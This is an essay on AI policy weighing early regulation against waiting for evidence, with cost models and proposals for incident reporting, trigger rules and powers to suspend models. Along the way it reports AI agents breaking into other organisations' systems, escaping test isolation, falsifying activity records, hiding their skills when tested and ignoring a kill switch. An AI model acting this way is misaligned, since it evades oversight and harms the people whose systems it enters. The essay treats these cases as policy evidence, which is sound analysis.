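Some critics of early AI regulation would not count the stalled bills of 2026 as a failure. They think governments write bad rules when they have little evidence, and can usually write better ones later. Their opponents reply that the evidence may arrive too late, or only with the disaster. Either side can be right, depending on how burdensome the rule is, how large the harm would be, and how likely a timely warning is.

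### The case against early rules

Lawmakers who act early can target the wrong danger. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A legislature that acted on the February announcement might have restricted models that a student can now run on a laptop, and it would not have anticipated agents that break into other companies' computers.

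Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that governments should leave their existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with other computer systems. Casado has an interest in the outcome, since his firm invests in AI companies and its founders help fund Leading the Future. But marginal risk is still the right thing to measure, because a rule cannot prevent harm that would happen anyway. If a chatbot only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, for example, a law against it prevents very little.

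Early rules can also protect large companies. If a mandatory audit costs $2 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $10 million would spend 20 percent. Legislators can avoid this by exempting smaller developers from the main duties, as California, New York and Illinois did.

Delaying a technology can also harm people. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. Patents are a rough measure of progress, and some of the implants that weren't developed might have been unsafe. Still, patients don't know which treatments they have gone without, so this harm is as hard to see as a prevented disaster.

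Finally, legislators may not fix a bad rule after passing it. In *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, James Pethokoukis, an American writer on economic policy, gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Pethokoukis thinks that its drag on the economy was obvious almost from the start, yet Congress left it largely alone for decades. Romano makes the same complaint about laws passed in a crisis. Supporters of the environmental act would answer that it has lasted because it is useful, so its age alone doesn't show that it is a bad rule.

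### AI as a normal technology

Waiting is much safer if AI changes society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the change will be slow. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but they expect the change to take decades, however quickly AI methods improve, because companies have to build products with those methods and people have to change how they work.

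Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and predate most of the agents that caused trouble in 2026.

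Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Regulators and customers who have seen such failures move carefully, which gives governments time to write rules for each use as it appears.

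Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash as an example of good regulation after the event. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission approved new "circuit breakers", which pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. Waiting worked because investors survived the crash, there were records of what caused it, and the commission already had authority over stock exchanges.

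The essay recommends that governments reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to failures. It opposes drastic measures based on the fear of losing control of a superintelligence, which it argues would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A legal scholar notes in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal research, that this argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

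The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development, and the attack began in an internal test. Safety reviews like a hospital's also would not slow down a criminal with a stolen model. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Hugging Face recovered quickly, as a resilient society should. Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first and then speed up. The history of electricity cannot settle that objection, because electric motors did not help design their successors, as AI might.

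### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described two ways to ease the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting too long. A company or government can decide in advance which test results will trigger which precautions, so that people don't have to debate the response from scratch when a result comes in. Or it can require developers to show evidence of safety before they release a model, so that a lack of evidence delays the release. Both approaches require someone to collect the evidence.

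Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding proof before regulating can keep companies from gathering that proof. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on which technical and management decisions had caused it. Lawyers also commonly warn companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If a government will not regulate without evidence, and companies hold most of that evidence, a company benefits from not investigating the dangers of its products too closely.

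The industry also influences published research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with earlier ones from tobacco and fossil fuel interests. In 1965, for instance, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

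This comparison has the same selection problem as histories of disasters, because few people remember the times somebody asked for more evidence and the danger turned out to be small.

Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, for not disclosing that five of them had company ties. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The article called for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for lighter rules.

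Casper and colleagues reach a similar position by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, much as a ban on an ingredient limits food companies. Process rules govern how developers work, and are more like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. The first author of the 2024 article was also one of the California report's two lead writers, and that report likewise recommended policies that generate evidence, so the two camps are closer on this point than their slogans suggest.

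The paper lists 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California, New York and Illinois have since added several more.

Opponents worry that reporting duties would lead to stricter rules or more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded people that stricter rules were necessary. That is a good reply, because the objection amounts to an argument for keeping the public uninformed, but reporting would still cost money. The American cyber incident rule shows how long a reporting duty can take to put in place when it covers 316,000 organisations. A duty on a handful of frontier developers should be far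 simpler.

### A small model of waiting

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't estimate the danger from AI. In this example, a rule costs *c* and would prevent a harm of size *H*. The danger is real with probability *p*, and if it is real, a usable warning arrives in time with probability *q*.

A government that acts now pays *c* for certain. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger is not real. If the danger is real, it pays *c* later when a warning comes, and suffers *H* when none does. On average, waiting therefore costs:

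*p* × [*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *H*]

Suppose a rule imposes a loss of 1 and prevents a harm of 100 from a danger that has a 10 percent chance of being real. If warnings arrive in time 80 percent of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100), or 2.08, about twice the loss from acting now. If the harm is only 20, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20), or 0.48, about half the loss from acting now. With the same chance of a timely warning, a government should therefore wait for evidence of a moderate danger but act early on a severe one.

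The table shows how likely a timely warning has to be before waiting is the cheaper choice, under several assumptions about the rules.

| Assumption | Harm of 100 | Harm of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late rules both cost 1 and work fully | Above 0.91 | Above 0.53 |
| A late rule costs 5 | Above 0.95 | Above 0.67 |
| A late rule costs 10 | Waiting is never cheaper | Waiting is never cheaper |
| An early rule prevents half the harm, and legislators cannot correct it | Above 0.40 | Any chance of a warning is enough |
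| An early rule prevents half the harm, and legislators can correct it for 1 more after a warning | Above 0.80 | Any chance of a warning is enough |

Late rules may well cost more, because companies will have built products and data centres around the old ones, and a frightened legislature may overreact. Russell predicts an extreme version, in which the public would demand a complete shutdown after a disaster. Early rules may be partly wrong, as the EU's first proposal was. For the larger harm, the worst case is an early mistake that nobody can correct. If legislators can amend the rule, the threshold moves most of the way back to its original level, so critics who fear bad early laws have a strong reason to ask for review dates and adjustable definitions.

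Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 10 percent figure. They argued in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. They are right that nobody can measure *p* as an insurer measures the risk of fire, but a government that waits is still assuming that *p* is low. With a harm of 100 and an even chance of a timely warning, waiting has the lower expected loss only if the probability that the danger is real is below 2 percent. Officials who refuse to estimate that probability can at least ask whether they believe it is that low.

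Information also has value in the model. If the harm is 100, raising the chance of a timely warning by ten percentage points reduces the average cost of waiting by 0.99, almost as much as the rule itself costs. A cheap reporting duty that achieved this would be worth having even if the government otherwise intended to wait, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for process rules.

### Option value and irreversibility

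Option value is what a decision-maker gains by delaying a decision until more is known. In the example with a harm of 20 and an 80 percent chance of a warning, the average loss is 1 from acting now, 2 from never acting, and 0.48 from waiting and then deciding, so the option value is 0.52. This value depends on being able to use the information. If the chance of a timely warning falls to 50 percent, the average loss from waiting rises to 1.05, slightly more than from acting now.

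The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. A government that floods a valley to build a dam can't get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. Waiting can be right even when the dam's expected benefits are somewhat larger than its costs, because new information may show that the valley is worth more than the dam.

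Both sides of the AI debate can argue for delaying a step that is hard to undo. A legislator might want to delay a statute for fear that it will never be repealed, or delay a model's release for fear that the model can never be recalled. The decision should depend on which step is harder to undo.

Most AI rules are easier to undo than the release of a model. The EU took only eight months to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, and a legislature can write an expiry date into any statute, but nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded. Some harms from regulation are also permanent. If a rule delays a medicine, repealing it doesn't help the people who died waiting. Winter and Bullock propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments build up their ability to regulate while they wait for evidence.

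### Two economic models of adoption

Economists have formally modeled the closely related question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that come to light as a "disaster". If that happens, some sectors cannot switch back.

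The model rests on four main assumptions:

- a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster;
- damage is usually larger than what the technology produces;
- society learns from the passage of time, whether or not it uses the technology;
- each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so "no news is good news".

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that the technology will cause a disaster starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage of between one and five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. By the paper's formula, the chance of a future disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40.

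The best path for adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Only about 3 to 5 percent of sectors should be using the technology after 20 years. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly because the irreversible damage it can do also grows faster. More of its benefits also lie in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of them.

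In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use according to the damage it could do in each sector, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous sectors while the others choose freely. They present the paper as a first attempt and admit that nobody knows the right values for its parameters. Their result about growth reverses in sectors where the damage would be small, and a faster-improving technology should spread sooner there.

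Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes one assumption and reaches a different conclusion. He supposes that people discover harms by using AI, so slow adoption also slows learning about those harms. For example, a laboratory test might show that a new social media algorithm is harmless in the short term, but miss what happens when millions of people change their behaviour in response.

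In a simplified version of his model, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 40 percent chance of also doing damage of 3 in each. Using AI in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3), but it reveals whether AI is harmful. The government can then drop AI in the second period if it is harmful, or gain another 1 if it isn't. This adds 0.6 on average, for a total gain of 0.4, which a cautious government might forgo because of the first-period loss. If nobody can switch the technology off, the second period also loses 0.2 on average, for a total loss of 0.4.

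Gans therefore favours faster adoption mainly where people can reverse it. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. This makes sense for AI in schools or offices, where one town can learn from another's bad result, but much less for a model that might help someone release a pathogen, because one experiment could do all the harm. Gans was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, not human extinction.

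Neither model fits frontier AI closely. Both concern adoption across the economy, but the most capable AI systems can cause harm before the public uses them. Gans distinguishes learning in a laboratory from learning through use, but the attack on Hugging Face started in a laboratory test. Tests can therefore be dangerous as well as informative, which strengthens the case for rules on how companies run them.

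### Would a warning come in time?

The incidents of 2026 suggest that some warning will probably precede a catastrophe. Within a few months, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into other organisations' systems, and none of the known cases caused mass harm. A supporter of waiting could say that the world is getting the early evidence it needs.

An incident is a usable warning only if officials hear about it, draw the right lesson and put a rule into force before the larger harm, so *q* is lower than the chance that an incident happens. Suppose, again for illustration, that a revealing incident has a 95 percent chance of coming before the larger harm, and that officials then have an 80 percent chance of hearing about it, an 80 percent chance of understanding it and a 50 percent chance of acting in time. Then *q* is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.30, which is well below both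 thresholds in the table's first row.

Events in 2026 give reason to doubt the later steps. The public learned of the May break-ins by Google's model only after OpenAI's announcement in July, people drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face attack, and no federal safety statute had followed by early December. Officials moved much faster against Fable 5, where they already had a power they could use. A usable warning is therefore more likely for dangers that an agency can already act on than for failures inside a company.

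Small incidents may also reveal little about the largest danger. Companies can learn from break-ins how agents escape from test systems, but not whether a model can guide a novice through making a virus. Even a warning about the right danger can mislead people about its scale. The Center for AI Policy cites Mount St. Helens, a volcano in Washington State, as proof that experts can foresee a disaster without recent examples. Earthquakes began two months before the May 1980 eruption, and officials closed the surrounding area. But the volcano exploded sideways with unexpected force, and many of the 57 people it killed were outside the closed zone.

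Frequent warnings can make people less careful. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If each flight had a 5 percent chance of disaster, there would still be a 63 percent chance of nine safe flights, so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Engineers had also found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, but because those shuttles returned safely, managers gradually came to accept the damage. An AI company that has contained ten escaped agents could similarly become confident that it will contain the eleventh.

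Unlike volcanoes and rockets, an AI model may hide the evidence. Some models can already detect when someone is testing them, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and some of the agents in the July attack falsified records of their activity. Investigators discovered those falsifications but might miss those of a more capable model. The number of visible incidents could then fall while the danger grew. In both economic models, a period without bad news is reassuring, but that holds only if the bad news would have come out. Before taking comfort from a quiet 2027, governments will need to know how hard companies looked for incidents and whether they had to report them.

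## What can governments prepare before a crisis?

A government that isn't ready to restrict frontier AI can still shorten the time between an incident and a binding order. Researchers and legislators have proposed six main kinds of preparation. Some would require almost nothing of AI companies, while others would give officials powers that a bad government could abuse.

### Hearing about incidents early

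California, New York and Illinois let companies keep most AI incidents private until someone is hurt. Aviation provides an example of earlier reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Similarly, under the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

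Reporting helps governments notice problems sooner, but only if somebody reads the reports and knows what to do. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a government clearinghouse for warnings about the models that companies use internally. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send it reports in a standard format. Its staff would rank them by severity and pass them to standing groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would already have a plan for the first steps, such as isolating a network. The staff could also notice when a trick for bypassing one company's safeguards worked on its competitors' models. In the United States, Mehta would have the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and the government's testing institute assess them,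 but neither has a legal mandate to do so, so the scheme would have to start as a voluntary pilot.

Employees can reveal what their company doesn't disclose. California's SB 53 protects staff who disclose a catastrophic risk, but Winter and Bullock note that it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. But releasing a dangerous model may be legal. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Mythos to the public without warning. American railway workers already have broader protection, which covers reports of any hazardous safety condition. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would similarly protect AI workers who report that the public faces a "substantial and specific" danger.

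Outside evaluators need access to models, and some kinds of access are much more useful than others. Mehta suggests counting an hour of testing through the public interface as 0.2 hours of testing with full access to a model's internals. The weights are placeholders, but such a measure would prevent a company from advertising months of outside testing when it had shown the testers very little. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including no legal right to test models, no mandatory incident reporting and inadequate protection for whistleblowers.

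Even complete information about an incident may achieve little if the government receiving it can't act on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) observes that reporting laws rest on the assumption that whoever receives a report can trace the incident's cause, contain the incident and repair the damage. Few governments have anyone who can do this for frontier AI.

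### Building capacity without restricting anyone

Winter and Bullock's essay *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, is the fullest case for creating that ability in advance. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on being able to regulate well later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years;
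- nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them;
- a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight;
- building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

If all four are right, a government that waits for certainty will start hiring too late. Winter and Bullock would write the American testing institute into law and give it more money. They would raise pay for technical staff, because companies can offer them many times a government salary, and create a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. They also want better security at AI companies, because a government cannot control a model that a foreign power has already stolen.

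They also want regulators, not legislators, to define which models a rule covers. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. Although that figure excludes earlier research, it would have made the bill's threshold look outdated almost at once. A regulator could have revised the threshold fairly quickly, while the legislature would have had to pass another bill.

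This kind of preparation speeds up drafting and enforcement, which a crisis does little to accelerate. Winter and Bullock defend the expense by arguing that, given what is at stake, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless is worth paying for. But the same reasoning would justify almost any programme that might help, so a finance minister could not use it to choose between them. It is enough to make the more modest point that the US government could double its own institute's small budget for less than Leading the Future spent on the 2026 midterms.

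The more serious objection is that building capacity leaves the political obstacle in place unless governments also have a duty to act. Britain built the best-funded testing institute in the world, but it still had no frontier AI law when the institute warned ministers in November 2026. In the earlier example, where officials have to hear about an incident, understand it and act on it, the chance of a usable warning was about 30 percent. Perfect reporting and expertise would raise it only to about 48 percent, because politicians would still act in time only about half the time.

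Winter and Bullock reply that stricter measures, such as a treaty banning frontier development, have no realistic chance in the near future, so people who want those measures should support building capacity as well. This is reasonable, although a minister can also point to a well-staffed institute as proof that the problem is under control. Other critics fear the opposite, that regulators with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their proposals only involve gathering information or recruiting staff, and that elected politicians can supervise the rest.

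### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can also pass a rule now that takes effect only after a stated event or test result. They then make the hard decision before it is needed, which saves time at the deciding and enacting stages. American stock exchanges have a rule like this, which normally stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and no official had to order it.

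Anyone can look up a share index, but somebody has to measure what an AI model can do. A workable law would separate three tasks:

- **Setting the threshold.** The legislature names the danger and the consequence, and an expert regulator chooses the test and the score and can revise both.
- **Measuring the model.** Independent evaluators run the test, and the regulator assigns them so that a developer cannot pick a lenient one.
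- **Certifying the result.** The regulator declares within a few days whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the precaution applies while the developer appeals.

If dangerous models are rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a regulator tests 20 models a year, one of which has a dangerous skill, with a test that is right 90 percent of the time. On average, it will flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two in three alarms will be false. If a second, independent test has to confirm the first, fewer than one in five alarms will be false, but the chance of missing the dangerous model rises from 10 to 19 percent. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage the credibility of a threshold and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen. The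 regulator could therefore require light precautions after one failed test and heavy ones after two. However, a model that recognises a test and hides its skill would pass both.

A threshold based on capability alone also ignores how a company is using the model. Mehta proposes a rough measure that multiplies the effective computing power used in training by the model's autonomy and its reach into other systems. Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected models in use. A model with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 would score 40 percent of its computing power. A model sealed inside a test system would otherwise score close to zero however capable it was, so Mehta sets a minimum value for the reach of very capable models. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this minimum matters, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated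 but escaped.

#### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

AI companies adopted triggers before governments did. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what those models required. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy in February 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the new version makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that others can verify.

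Mengesha explains that companies resist fixed triggers because a trigger takes away managers' freedom to respond to competition, and because the company that slows down bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. A company that pauses alone may also let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic's change of policy was therefore understandable, but it shows that a government planning for an emergency can't rely much on such a promise. No outsider could make the company keep it. By then California law required Anthropic to follow its published safety plan, but the law lets a developer change the plan if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

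Companies still pause voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to improve safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But the company chose the length of the delay and could end it early. A legal trigger that applied to every developer in a country would at least remove the fear of falling behind domestic rivals.

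Mengesha suggests an option between a promise and a law. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure companies and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, saying what they would do in a given scenario. Each could back its plan with a bond, money it would lose if the scenario occurred and it failed to act. The bond would have to be large, since $10 million is only 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. Someone would also have to certify that the scenario had occurred.

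The registry could help even companies that distrust each other. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players could avoid a catastrophe if together they contributed enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, although they would all have preferred to cooperate. Companies could learn from a published trigger when their rivals intend to act, though not where the real danger lies.

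### A power to suspend a model

If officials already have the power to suspend a model, they can act in a crisis without waiting for a new law. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic showed how quickly such a power can take effect, but there were no published criteria for using it. More recent proposals offer criteria, and they differ most over whether a judge must approve a suspension first.

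Anthropic has lobbied for a bill that would give independent evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The danger would have to threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release.

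A California government report recommends letting state officials order an AI shutdown, but only if the developer is unable or unwilling to contain a grave danger, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The order would stay in force while courts heard the company's appeal. Companies would have to prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, and independent experts would test the plans regularly. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

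Requiring a judge's approval before an emergency order protects companies from a vindictive government, but the judge may need days to understand technical evidence while a model is still causing harm. Letting officials act first is safer in a fast emergency if the order expires quickly. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations without a vote, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. For AI, a statute could let officials suspend a model for seven days under published criteria and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly want emergency powers to have defined triggers, court-enforced limits and strict transparency. They also want governments to be able to demand data from companies quickly.

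Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their plan, citing a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for a lawful position in contract talks. They acknowledge that officials might need such powers in a real emergency. Their caution is a good argument against broad powers, but a narrow power is harder to misuse. If officials can only switch off a named model for a week, they cannot use that power to force a company to build something for them.

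Suspension can also fail for technical reasons. The California report acknowledges that officials would struggle to disable a model already running on independent servers. It therefore calls for the shutdown tests to check that a model cannot resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent has already failed to respond to a kill switch, and staff had to stop it manually.

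Careless definitions are another weakness. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) indicates that the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier complains that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The scope of a shutdown matters because hospitals and other essential services may depend on the same model. Officials should be able to stop a training run or cut off an agent's internet access without taking a whole service offline.

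### A duty to answer warnings

Ministers can ignore an official warning more easily if nobody expects a reply. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires one. The Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body, reports to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year, and the government must publish its response by 15 October. If ministers set a different emissions limit from the one the committee recommended, they must explain why.

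American transport law requires a faster response. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, makes a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary must say within 90 days whether the department will carry it out and give reasons for any refusal.

Parliament could give the AI Security Institute a similar role. The institute would publish its warnings, with any dangerous details removed, and ministers would have 30 days to accept or reject each recommendation and set a date for action. This would shorten the deciding stage, mostly for slow dangers that ministers might otherwise never address. The institute would have to start making recommendations, which it avoided in its 2025 trends report. It would also need the right to publish, because a prime minister could otherwise keep its warnings private. Prime Minister Burnham responded to its November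 2026 letter within a day, but the public could read the letter only because, according to 10 Downing Street, he had asked the institute to publish it.

By convention, British governments already reply to parliamentary committees within two months, so a reply to *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, was due in January 2027. Such replies often promise only to consider the matter. A statute could require more specific replies but could not ensure their quality.

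The aftermath of TWA Flight 800 shows the limits of a duty to respond. In December 1996 the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that airlines reduce explosive vapour in fuel tanks. The Federal Aviation Administration did not require this until July 2008. British courts ruled government climate plans unlawful in 2022 and 2024, but those cases depended on the Climate Change Act's binding emissions targets, not on the duty to respond. Such a duty makes inaction more embarrassing, but it works best alongside an obligation that a court can enforce. It could also tempt ministers to appoint advisers who issue fewer warnings.

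### Drafts, treaties and exercises

Britain's Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. Officials could move that fast because they had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic after a 2016 exercise called Cygnus. But Mengesha and colleagues note that influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that planners did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Officials had also carried out only some of Cygnus's recommendations by the time COVID-19 arrived, and Parliament had little time to examine the bill. Governments could give critics more time to find flaws in emergency AI bills by publishing them before a crisis.

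#### Treaties in parts

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend the same approach for treaties. Before a crisis, governments would agree on the core of a treaty, including the main duties and how to check compliance. They would keep other parts as modules, which they could choose or adapt to fit the crisis. Where possible, they would rely on existing bodies to enforce the treaty. For example, the core might require countries to notify each other of a dangerous AI incident, while separate modules might cover biological weapons and models that escape control.

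One precedent for drafting an agreement early is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol. These gases had replaced CFCs and spared the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. A draft amendment led by the United States had been ready for years before enough countries agreed. Having a draft ready saved time, but the long wait shows that a finished text cannot create political will. An AI treaty drafted in advance would not resolve China's objection to inspections or Washington's reluctance to accept limits on its companies.

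Smaller arrangements need less agreement between governments. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest emergency contacts, like the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and joint response teams from allied AI safety institutes. They also recommend crisis exercises in which officials practise explaining an incident to the public, because disputes over the cause of COVID-19 made cooperation harder.

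#### Planning for abilities instead of predictions

An exercise prepares officials for the scenario that its organisers imagined. To prepare more broadly, defence and disaster agencies already use capability-based planning, which identifies what a government must be able to do across many different crises. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues applied it to four types of AI danger: loss of control, extreme concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they varied three yes-or-no features for each type, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives up to eight combinations. They then asked which government abilities each scenario required, and whether a competent government could improvise them in time.

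Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency cut off the servers, all without knowing how likely the event is. This is useful in Britain, whose national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or seem extremely unlikely.

The team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, and no more than two people rated each one, so the results are illustrative. They judged only one of the 13 to be something a government could usually improvise. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a government with most of the necessary abilities might still fail. Abilities to coordinate people and institutions were useful in the widest range of scenarios. The cheapest preparation these results suggest is to name a lead agency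 for each type of crisis and check that it can reach the right people at companies and allied governments. The method does not determine when to act, so governments also need triggers for action and legal powers.

#### China's emergency plans

Zhang and colleagues report that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. Guidelines issued that September set out how generative AI providers should prepare. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and divide emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Chinese officials already use these phases for floods and epidemics, so they would not have to invent a procedure during an AI emergency.

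The guidelines are only recommendations, and Zhang and colleagues consider the preventive side underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures at each level of capability. A voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 already takes this approach. Models that approach a "yellow line" need stronger precautions, and further development or release can be stopped if a model crosses a "red line".

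An emergency system also depends on people passing on bad news. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a national network through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. Local officials in Wuhan kept early COVID-19 cases out of the network.

### A serious incident, day by day

Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a developer's test system on day 0, copies itself to rented servers and begins breaking into hospital networks. Nobody has died, and the country has no frontier AI statute except where noted in the table. All durations are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts.

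| Step | No preparation | Emergency power only | All six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer discovers the escape | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| The government learns of it | 14 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| One department takes charge | 10 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| Experts get access and establish what happened | 45 days | 45 days | 4 days |
| Officials draft a bill | 60 days | None needed | None needed |
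| The legislature passes it | 150 days | None needed | None needed |
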